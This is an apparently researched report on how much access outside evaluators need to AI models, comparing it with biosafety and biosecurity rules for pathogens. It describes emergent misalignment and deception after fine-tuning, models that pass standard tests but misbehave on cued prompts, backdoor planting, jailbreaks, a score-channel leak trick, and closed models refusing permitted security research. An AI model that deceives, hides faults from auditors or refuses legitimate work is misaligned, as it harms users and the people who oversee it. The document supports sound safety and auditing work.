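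The teaching control is the more informative because it keeps the answers fixed and changes only the request. It shows that insecure code alone is not enough to cause the effect. The secure control is harder to interpret. Dubiński and colleagues say that the secure examples used the same prompts as the insecure ones, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the two sets share less than 5 per cent of their prompts. If so, some of the difference between those models could come from what the users asked. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the assistant's behaviour has an innocent explanation. Giving flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is helpful, but giving the same code to a user who doesn't know it is flawed looks malicious.

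Later work weakened this result without overturning it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training on the teaching examples with GPT-4.1 and got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training prompts, mentioning preparation for a class and a legitimate purpose, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the reworded questions, so the wording alone was not the cause. Stating a good purpose in the training data seems to have prevented most of the misalignment and, in GPT-4.1, confined the rest to conversations that resemble the training data.

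The basic effect has held up fairly well. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families it covers, two from OpenAI and two from the Chinese Qwen series. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code did worse on six benchmarks, with the largest change, 23.1 percentage points, on deception. But the same paper cites earlier work that found no effect in Qwen3-32B.

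A criminal would gain much less from this experiment than from OpenAI's. Someone who wants help with malware needs a model that does what it's told, and a model that also lies and gives its user bad advice is a poor tool. Such a model would be more useful to a saboteur who wanted to harm other people's customers. Much of the research's value is in preventing accidents, since a company could fine-tune a model on careless data for an ordinary purpose and end up with a model it never meant to build.

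### What activations and gradients reveal

A toy model with two internal units shows what an auditor gains from seeing inside. Suppose its weights are 2 and 1, so its output is twice the first activation plus the second. Prompt A produces activations of 3 and 0, and prompt B produces 1 and 4. The output is 6 in both cases, so an auditor who sees only outputs can't tell that the model reached it in two different ways.

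Suppose someone retrains the model and the second weight changes from 1 to −1. Prompt A still gives 6 because its second activation is zero, so the changed weight has no effect. Prompt B now gives 2 − 4 = −2. An auditor who had tested only prompts like A would report that the model had not changed.

The auditor could have seen this problem in the gradient, which here measures how fast the output changes as each weight changes. In this model, the gradient for each weight equals the corresponding activation, so the values are 3 and 0 for prompt A and 1 and 4 for prompt B. The zero means that changing the second weight has no effect on the output for prompt A, so the auditor should look for prompts that use the second unit. With enough access, the auditor can also test causes directly. For example, setting the second activation to zero on prompt B in the original model lowers the output from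 6 to 2, so that unit contributed 4 of the 6.

The best-known argument for giving auditors such access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper led by Stephen Casper. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, auditors who see only outputs can try just a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions influence which ones they choose. They may also explain what they see incorrectly because they know too little about how the model works.

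Experiments on emergent misalignment have since produced a real version of prompts A and B. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples, 25 per cent were misaligned. An auditor who asked only the standard questions would have passed the model. The researchers found the fault from outputs alone, but they knew what was in the training data and therefore which cue to try.

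A model's internals could help an auditor who doesn't know the cue. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler patterns that people can try to interpret. Several of these patterns were associated with misalignment. One, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, controlled it most strongly, and they could use it to predict whether a model would be misaligned.

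They also reported that a few hundred harmless training examples restored a misaligned model's alignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that such a repair can leave a fault that the usual test would miss. After they trained their misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless examples, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The rate was ten times higher with the code-like format, but it was still only 0.41 per cent, so the repair had mostly worked.

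A model's internals can even help predict the effects of fine-tuning before it takes place, when the fine-tuned model has no outputs to test. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the training prompts through the original model and averaged the activations, then measured how far the activations for each of 822 ordinary chat prompts were from that average. After training, the prompts that had been closest tended to draw the most "evil" answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always drew more evil answers. For the original models' answers, the correlation was close to zero.

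The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how precise the forecast is. Li and colleagues reported results for the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. They also averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which reduces the noise from single answers. The scores came from an AI model whose ratings agreed only moderately with those of human judges (a correlation of 0.60). A developer could still use such a measurement to decide which prompts to test first after fine-tuning.

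Li and colleagues dispute the explanation, suggested by Wang and colleagues' results, that a misaligned model has taken on something like an evil character. If it had, different kinds of bad training should change a model's internals in similar ways. In one model, Olmo, training on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice did produce similar changes, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But the changes from medical advice and from insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. When the team removed the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model, the medical model became more misaligned. An auditor therefore can't assume that a detector that works on one kind of bad training will work on another.

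These researchers had trained the models themselves, so they knew there was a fault to find. Independent auditors rarely get that much access. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and released products. They propose four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. Better tools for reading a model's internals would help with the technical obstacles.

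Knowing a model's internals can also help repair it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* describes an earlier method that blocks selected internal directions during fine-tuning. In one model, this method reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold. But finding where a model represents refusal also helps someone who wants to suppress refusal.

### How RUSI rates reading and changing internals

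Hurel and colleagues at RUSI tried to compare these dangers in an Access–Risk Matrix. For each kind of access an outside tester might have, they rated how much it would contribute to each of eight risks. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps noticeably, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. The table gives their ratings for querying a model, reading its internals and changing them.

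| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | No rating |
| Tampering with the model | No rating | No rating | High |
| Jailbreak or other safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure of sensitive material | Low | High | Medium |
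| Theft of login credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after it should have ended | Medium | No rating | High |

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access overall because it lets an attacker alter the model's behaviour directly. Someone who can save changes to the weights can remove the safeguards permanently or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

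The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues based on published research, public incidents and discussions with specialists. They call the ratings indicative and open to revision. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and companies disclose few incidents that could confirm or refute the ratings. The matrix covers only closed models. It estimates how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Changing a model's internals therefore isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as reading them, even though changing them has four "high" ratings and reading them has two.

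The category of "changing internals" is also very broad. It includes both fine-tuning through a developer's interface, which may give the tester a private copy that no customer uses, and full access to edit the weights. The danger of tampering with a model that other people rely on applies mainly to full edit access. A developer that used the matrix to refuse all fine-tuning would treat the two as equally risky and lose the kind of test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

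### Is reading alone safer?

Reading a model's internals is safer if the tester sees activations and gradients while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the tester can't plant a backdoor or leave the safeguards switched off for the next user. But what the tester learns about the safeguards can still help the tester or someone else get past them later, which is why RUSI rates reading as a medium risk for jailbreaks.

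That knowledge may also apply to other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious users may be able to study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If so, keeping a closed model's internals secret protects it only partly, because an attacker can study the internals of a model that anyone can download and then try the results on the closed model through an ordinary account.

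A tester who can read all of a model's weights and save them has a copy of the model, so a rule that allows reading but forbids changes would protect only the developer's own copy. This fits RUSI's rating for theft, which is higher for reading than for changing.

A ban on changing a model's internals would also greatly hinder researchers. In the toy model, the auditor learned how much the second unit contributed by setting its activation to zero. RUSI counts that as changing the internals, although the change lasts for a single run and doesn't alter the weights. Without such experiments, an auditor can report that a pattern appears whenever a model lies, but has much weaker grounds for saying that the pattern causes the lie.

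Whether a tester reads or changes a model therefore seems to be the wrong basis for deciding what access to allow. A tester who reads all the weights may leave with a complete copy, but one who alters activations for a single run on the developer's servers can't take the model away or affect anyone else's use of it. A developer would do better to ask whether a change outlasts the session and whether the weights can leave its servers, and to allow temporary experiments through remote access or a sealed computing environment.

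## Whether research can make do with less access

An evaluator testing whether a model can write exploits needs to know how often it succeeds, while a criminal needs one complete exploit that works on a real server. The passes and failures on 100 tasks amount to 100 bits of information, about as much as 12 characters of text, while even a short exploit may run to 2,000 characters. In principle, a developer could give the evaluator the results and withhold the exploits. Researchers and companies have tried several ways to limit access, but most do more to prevent theft of the model than misuse of it.

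### The least access that suffices

Bucknall and Trager propose "minimally sufficient access", or giving researchers only the access their work requires. To find out how much that is, they recorded which kinds of access 66 safety papers used and interviewed 12 researchers. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied only on a developer's public programming interface. Fourteen studied models that the researchers or their employers had built, and nine studied models that anyone could download. Of the 15 evaluation papers, five used only a programming interface.

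These counts show the access researchers used, which may be more than they needed. The counts also miss projects that researchers dropped for lack of access, since those produced no paper. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access could decide whether a project went ahead. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) write in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that work on access often relies on theoretical risks and benefits because there is so little data on the real ones.

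Some reductions in access hinder research very little. Interpretability researchers often train a probe, a small program that uses a model's activations to predict something about the model, such as whether it is lying. Bucknall and Trager point out that the researcher may not need to see the activations to train the probe. Researchers can also set part of a model to zero and watch what changes without knowing the original value.

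Some extra access would also help research without helping criminals much. One researcher explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human feedback, and learned after publication that this was wrong. The developer could have prevented the mistake by briefly stating how it trained the model. A competitor might want such details, but someone planning a cyberattack has little use for them.

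Limiting researchers to the minimum access they need does not work for dangerous-capability evaluations. Evaluators often need at least to query a model without safety mitigations, and that is all most misusers want. Withholding the model's internals doesn't remove this overlap, and RUSI's matrix gives querying and reading internals the same rating for real-world harm.

### Remote interfaces and locked rooms

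Researchers who do need internals could work on them remotely, by sending instructions such as "record these activations" to the developer's servers, which would return the results. A misuser with this kind of access can't run the model unobserved, pass it on or keep it after the project ends, but can still use whatever the model writes. The interface may also reveal more than the developer intends. Kembery and colleagues note that users may be able to extract information about one part of a model through access to another, for example by inferring the model's architecture from token probabilities.

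*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a proposed query interface that would support many auditing methods, but the researcher would lose privacy because the model's owner would have to view and approve all the audit code. A developer that knows the test questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence, for about half of 31 models, that test questions had leaked into the training data.

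Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use, including escorts, staff screening, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and a ban on connecting outside devices to the wireless network. In a room with no outside connection, a tester can't aim an exploit at a real server and would struggle to carry a long program out, but could memorise the one missing step in a laboratory procedure. Such a room therefore seems to protect better against cyber misuse than against chemical or biological misuse. Working on site also takes up the developer's staff time and leaves evaluators dependent on the company's equipment.

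A stricter arrangement gives the researcher no direct access to the model. The researcher sends a program, and the developer runs it and returns the result. This gives a misuser very little, because the developer can read both the program and its output before releasing anything. It also requires the evaluator to trust the company being evaluated to run the right program on the right model and report the result honestly. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs, could reduce the need for trust. But according to *Ensuring mutual privacy*, the schemes that use such proofs assume that the developer can see the whole audit.

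### What an enclave hides

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that two parties can share without showing each other what they put in. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the computer's chip, which uses them to sign a fingerprint of all the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check this fingerprint against the software they agreed on. If it matches, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the test questions, both encrypted. The chip also encrypts its working memory, so the company that owns the computer can't read it. Trask and colleagues explain that, if the software has no holes, that company and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection.

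In an early trial, AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used harmless stand-ins for the secret model and the secret test questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and that the questions came from a public biology dataset. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions, and the run took under two hours.

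Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, then did it with real secrets, putting Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave with unpublished questions that no model had processed. The questions covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. Staff at AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and judged them. AVERI never received the weights, and the enclave kept the questions from Google.

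But AVERI's staff could read every answer, so if the model had described a workable route to a chemical weapon, they would have had it. An enclave stops an authorised tester from taking the model, but not from using what the model writes. It may also make misuse harder to catch, because a developer can't monitor questions it can't read.

Trask and colleagues describe a general design that is stricter than their trial. Software inside the enclave scores the answers and sends out only aggregate results, and then the enclave shuts down. This version would limit misuse as well as theft, but the extra protection comes from withholding the answers, which a developer could do without an enclave.

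The trial also fell short of the guarantee against theft and leaks. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI accepted the arrangement without being able to inspect all of it. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and verified the enclave's signature, so AVERI had to trust the company it was keeping the questions from. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many, and nobody has yet shown that the method works across a large cluster. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now bigger obstacles than computing cost.

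### Scores without transcripts

If people can see only a model's scores, a misuser learns that the model can write an exploit but doesn't get the exploit. Evaluators, however, have to guess what produced the scores.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows that a score may not explain why a model failed. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says that progress curves alone can't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. This matters for forecasting because better software around the model might fix a planning problem within weeks.

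Scores can also hide refusals. Another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused AISI's shorter tasks, and the testers got past this by retrying a few times. Checking an automated scorer also requires reading some of what it scored. FAR.AI needed human judgements to learn how often its scorer missed a successful jailbreak.

A developer could return a little more than a score by labeling each attempt as solved, refused, out of time or wrong. Four labels take two bits per task, so the results for 100 tasks would still hold no more information than 25 characters of text. The labels would give the evaluator much of the missing explanation while giving a misuser almost nothing. But if the developer's own staff or software assigns them, the evaluator again has to trust the company.

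Even if the developer returns only scores, a dishonest evaluator who writes the scoring program could make the pattern of passes and failures spell out part of a stored answer. At 100 bits a run, extracting a 2,000-character exploit would take 160 runs, or about 2,400 if the developer returned only the total number of passes. Limiting the number of runs would therefore help a lot. So would having someone else read the program, although the evaluator would then have to reveal how the test works. As a compromise, Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. This doesn't fully prevent leaks, because the score still leaves the enclave.

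### Harmless tasks in place of harmful ones

An evaluator can also leave the model's answers readable and make the tasks harmless, as with AISI's simulated company network and FAR.AI's chemistry questions. Running such a test harms no one and gives a misuser no dangerous recipe, but the evaluator has to assume that skill at the harmless task predicts skill at the harmful one.

Some findings require working attacks on real software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 test on the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that users had not yet received as updates. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned the fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A test on a practice program with an invented flaw could have measured the same skill, but it couldn't have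 shown that Firefox users are exposed while they wait for an update. To show that, Epoch AI had to produce exploits that a criminal could have used.

Evaluators can reduce this danger by using old flaws that most people have already fixed, as Saebo and colleagues did with a 2016 flaw in PHP. But a model's training data may include descriptions of an old flaw, and the test would then measure memory as well as skill. In general, tasks that more closely resemble real attacks give evaluators more information, but their by-products are also more useful to anyone who steals them.

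### Open-weight models

Researchers who download an open-weight model can avoid negotiating with a developer. They can also keep their test questions private and repeat an experiment years later. AISI says open weights make certain kinds of safety research possible, including some of its own.

People who misuse models get all of this too. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that university researchers and FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of them.

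Open-weight models can therefore replace closed models for researchers only where they are capable enough, and there they are equally useful to criminals. Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a general index and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

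| Measurement | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Gap to closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General ability | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |

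Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for hacking, so by its own tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI used different tests, so its later figure doesn't show that the gap widened again. All these figures compare released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

For research into how models work in general, a gap of a few months probably matters less than it used to. In 2023, seven of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appeared only in the largest models, and one said that the best downloadable models were "maybe borderline viable" for some projects. A three-month delay is a much smaller handicap. But an evaluator can't decide whether a particular closed model is safe to release by testing a different one. Researchers also can't use open weights to test the classifiers on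 a closed developer's servers.

### Security researchers who switch

The technology news site TechCrunch reported on 23 July 2026 that AI companies' safeguards were impeding security researchers who attack software with permission. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language article that draws on the report, describes teams that turn to open-weight models on their own computers after a closed model refuses. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, said the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as the GLM series. An employee of a smartphone component maker said the model stops work as soon as it detects a security task.

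After its break-in that month, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, the company complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while safeguards blocked its own investigation. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. It also gives the companies' side, which is that attackers in recent breaches had persuaded models that the work was defensive.

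Researchers also switch to local models to keep their findings confidential. Antipov points out that an unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and sending it to an outside service risks a leak. Paolo Stagno, the chief technology officer of the security company Crowdfense, said that his colleagues use leading cloud models mostly for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). They prefer to find flaws and write exploits with local models, so that the material stays in-house. Looser filters wouldn't bring that work back to cloud models, but an enclave that hid the researcher's questions from the developer might.

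Other researchers said they use AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code, and don't find the filters much of an obstacle. This testimony all comes from a handful of people, and it doesn't show how many researchers have moved or whether moving has made their work worse.

Still, the switch weakens the case for guarding every closed model equally. If a criminal can download a model that hacks as well as the closed models of seven months ago, getting one of those older models without its safeguards would add little to what the criminal can already do. Developers could therefore give researchers deep access to it with less vetting than they need for their newest model. AISI's results cover only hacking, however, so this may not hold for biology. Kembery and colleagues also warn that attackers might use an unprotected older model to jailbreak a newer one. Before opening up an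 old model, a developer would need to test whether attacks that work on it also work on the current one.

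## How biosafety separates containment from misuse

Biology laboratories have long given researchers material that a terrorist would also want, and they manage accidents and misuse under separate rules. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as the practices and equipment that reduce the risk of unintentional exposure to, or release of, pathogens, and biosecurity as protection against unauthorised access, theft, misuse and intentional release. Biosafety rules can apply regardless of a scientist's intent, because a dropped flask can infect anyone, whereas biosecurity rules have to address people who might do harm on purpose.

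### Four levels of containment

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish the standard American reference, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. It describes four biosafety levels, each of which adds to the measures of the level below.

| Level | Typical agents | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
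| 1 | Microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill | Basic good practice, such as washing hands, keeping food out and disinfecting benches |
| 2 | Agents of moderate hazard | Training with pathogens, restricted entry during work, and a safety cabinet for anything that might splash or create an infectious mist |
| 3 | Agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | A cabinet or similar protection for all handling of infectious material, air that flows inwards, and two sets of self-closing doors |
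| 4 | Agents that are often fatal and have no vaccine or treatment, and related ones whose spread is unknown | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air, a shower on the way out, and a separate building or isolated zone |

A safety cabinet is a partly enclosed workbench that draws air away from the worker and filters it. The additions at level 2 come from *Biosafety Level 2 Criteria Based on Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which follows the manual's fifth edition. NIH's *Biosafety Level 3 (BL3)* (2024) describes the agents and cabinets at level 3, and a chart from North Dakota State University lists the suits, showers and separate buildings at level 4. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) shows that the sixth edition kept all four levels.

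A biosafety level applies to the laboratory and the work, though people often mistake it for a property of the pathogen. The trade magazine Lab Manager explains that pathogens are classified separately, into risk groups, and that the risk group is only one factor in choosing the level. What the scientist does with the pathogen also matters. In a chart from Florida State University, work with rabies virus, poliovirus or HIV moves up one level if it could create airborne droplets, involves infected animals or tissue, or uses large quantities.

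The fourth edition of the World Health Organization's (WHO's) *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* replaces the four biosafety levels with core requirements for every laboratory, heightened measures for riskier work and maximum containment for the most dangerous. The laboratory chooses among them by estimating how likely the work is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. In WHO's example of COVID-19 testing, people do rapid tests outside any laboratory, while growing the live virus requires heightened measures.

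Neither scheme depends on a scientist's motive. Suppose two people grow the same quantity of rabies virus in the same way, one to develop a vaccine and the other to infect a rival. They need the same biosafety cabinet, training and lab doors, because the virus is equally likely to escape in both cases. Most of these measures wouldn't stop the second person from deliberately infecting the rival.

BMBL is only advice, but other rules give it some force, including NIH's funding conditions, which currently cover work with engineered genetic material. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending these conditions to all biohazards. According to NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules, the draft would cover natural pathogens, toxins and genetically modified organisms other than plants. Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 would have to report every incident, including potential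 exposures. This requirement would still be about accidents, and it would apply whatever the research is for.

### Protecting pathogens from people

WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) is a companion to the biosafety manual and covers what WHO calls high-consequence material, technology and information, from the collection of a sample to its storage. Laboratories use its risk assessment template to look for threats and vulnerabilities, and to check whether staff have signed a confidentiality declaration. A laboratory that finds it has high-consequence material also has to do or review a biosafety assessment. The biosecurity and biosafety assessments inform each other, but neither replaces the other.

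In the United States, the strictest biosecurity rules apply to "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the programme jointly. The rules mainly covered transfers between laboratories until autumn 2001, when someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Congress then extended the rules to possession and use. According to the foreword to the fifth edition of BMBL, the anthrax attacks and the attacks of 11 September permanently changed how laboratories work. CDC added material on biosecurity to that edition.

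The federal regulations have four main parts:

- **Registration.** A laboratory must register before it can hold a select agent, and the registration specifies the agents, the rooms and the kind of work. It must also name an official who is responsible for compliance.
- **Personnel checks.** The FBI checks everyone who will have access against a list of legal disqualifications, such as a serious criminal conviction. For the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, the laboratory must also assess whether each person is suitable and keep doing so.
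- **Inventory.** For every agent in long-term storage, the laboratory records what it has, where it is, who took it out, when it came back and what the work was for.
- **Transfer.** The government must approve a shipment in advance. The recipient must confirm that it has arrived and report it if it is more than 48 hours late.

A laboratory must also report a theft, loss or release immediately. The regulations require a security plan and a separate biosafety plan. They direct laboratories to consider BMBL when writing the biosafety plan, which gives the advisory manual some legal weight.

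### One sample under both sets of rules

Suppose a farmer with a fever goes to a hospital, and the hospital's laboratory grows anthrax bacteria from a blood sample. The hospital isn't registered to hold anthrax, which is a Tier 1 select agent. An exemption for diagnosis lets it keep the sample briefly if it reports the finding, guards the sample, and destroys it or sends it to a registered laboratory within seven days. The hospital sends the sample to a university that studies vaccines.

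| Stage | Containment | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital identifies the bacteria | Level 2 for small diagnostic cultures | Report to the government, guard the sample, and destroy or transfer it within seven days |
| A courier takes it to the university | A leakproof tube inside a second sealed container and a rigid box | Advance approval, confirmation of arrival, and an alert if it is late |
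| The university stores it | A sealed, labelled tube in a laboratory freezer | A locked store, and an inventory entry with its location |
| A scientist grows a large culture | Level 3, because of the quantity | Only approved people may enter, and the laboratory logs each entry |
| The project ends | A tested method of killing the bacteria | A record that the laboratory destroyed the sample |

Containment requirements and staff approval change separately. When the scientist grows more of the bacteria, the university has to raise the containment level, even though she and her aims haven't changed. If a colleague takes over from her, the colleague needs FBI approval, but the doors and cabinets stay the same.

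The measures in the two columns also catch different failures. In 2015 the US Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had for years been sending live anthrax to laboratories that expected dead samples. The methods for killing the bacteria and checking that they were dead had failed. Better background checks wouldn't have helped, since nobody meant any harm.

### Stealing a sample is a separate act

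The separation works because a sample is a physical object in a particular place, so working with it in the laboratory and taking it away are separate acts. A university can let a scientist do everything her anthrax experiment requires and forbid her to remove samples, without having to guess why she wanted to study it. Locks and entry logs make theft harder, and an inventory may reveal it afterwards.

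An inventory protects bacteria less well than it would protect gold. It covers long-term storage, so a thief could take a drop from a working culture and the inventory would still match the freezer. A drop is enough because bacteria multiply. A single cell that divided every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day if it never ran out of food. But the thief still has to get the drop out of the building, and the institution has some chance of noticing before anyone is hurt.

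A model's weights are the AI developer's closest equivalent to the tube. They are stored on particular machines, and copying them is a separate act from using the model, so the developer can forbid it and watch for it. An inventory would not reveal a copy, because the original stays in place, but a very large file leaving the network might.

A model's answers don't have this protection. If an evaluator asks an unmitigated model for an exploit, the harmful product may be the text on their screen. The evaluator has permission to make the request, and receiving the answer is part of the job, so someone with the same access who intended misuse wouldn't need to take anything else. The enclave in the Gemini trial protected the weights but didn't prevent this kind of misuse. Developers can also contain accidents, such as a test agent breaking out of its test environment, without preventing it.

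Misusing a model's output usually requires a further act. A criminal has to run an exploit against someone's server, and a person with instructions for a chemical weapon still needs ingredients and a place to work. Criminal law forbids these acts, but the developer can't see them. Keeping the model in a locked room without an outside connection partly restores the separation between research and misuse, because long programs are hard to take out of the room, but people can still memorise short answers.

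### The trusted insider

Biology has a similar problem when the person who intends harm already has permission to be in the laboratory. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, may be an example. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent years working on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

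The main scientific evidence was genetic. Some of the bacteria in the letters had unusual mutations, and the FBI tested more than 1,000 samples from laboratories for four of these mutations. Only eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask, which Ivins had created and looked after. When the Justice Department closed the case in 2010, it called the flask the parent material of the spores and said that Ivins had acted alone. It also relied on other evidence, including late nights in the laboratory that it said Ivins couldn't explain.

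The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the laboratory work at the FBI's request and published its findings in 2011. It agreed that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source, but found that this wasn't proof, because the same mutations could have arisen independently in another culture and the FBI hadn't fully explored that possibility. The council concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not assess the rest of the case, so its review neither clears Ivins nor confirms his guilt. Other people also had access to the flask, and the FBI relied on ordinary detective work to rule them out.

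If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, he didn't have to break into a laboratory. He was allowed to handle the flask, and growing anthrax was part of his job. He would still have had to take spores out of the building, but his colleagues would have had little chance of telling his preparations from his normal work. Locks do little to stop someone who already has permission to enter. The US government later required suitability assessments for people who work with Tier 1 agents, which try to judge whether a person can be trusted with access.

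Insiders who misuse their access are a rare but difficult problem for biology laboratories. An AI developer faces a similar risk whenever it gives anyone an unmitigated model, because every tester is an insider. A tester who wants only a short answer doesn't have to smuggle anything out. Checks on people are therefore more important for AI than for most work with pathogens. But these checks may not catch every insider, since Ivins, if he was guilty, had worked at the laboratory for two decades.

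### When the published result is the hazard

In 2011 two research teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed between people. The teams wanted to find out whether it could gain that ability and which genetic changes health agencies should look for in birds.

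Both teams used laboratories with enhanced level 3 containment, and neither reported an escape. The argument was mostly about their papers, which they had submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. Anyone who read the methods might be able to make the virus without stealing a sample.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. It wanted the government to find a way to give those details to people who needed them, such as officials who track flu outbreaks. In January flu researchers announced a pause in this kind of experiment that lasted about a year.

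Nobody managed to set up a system for sharing the details with selected recipients. Experts who met at WHO in February 2012 concluded that one couldn't be set up quickly, because someone would have to decide who qualified and then stop the information from spreading further. They preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay. US export controls and freedom-of-information rules were another obstacle, because they limited what the government could share selectively or keep secret.

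At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's main results. The revised papers made the dangers clearer. For example, Fouchier's ferrets had not died from catching the virus through the air, though many people had assumed they had. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

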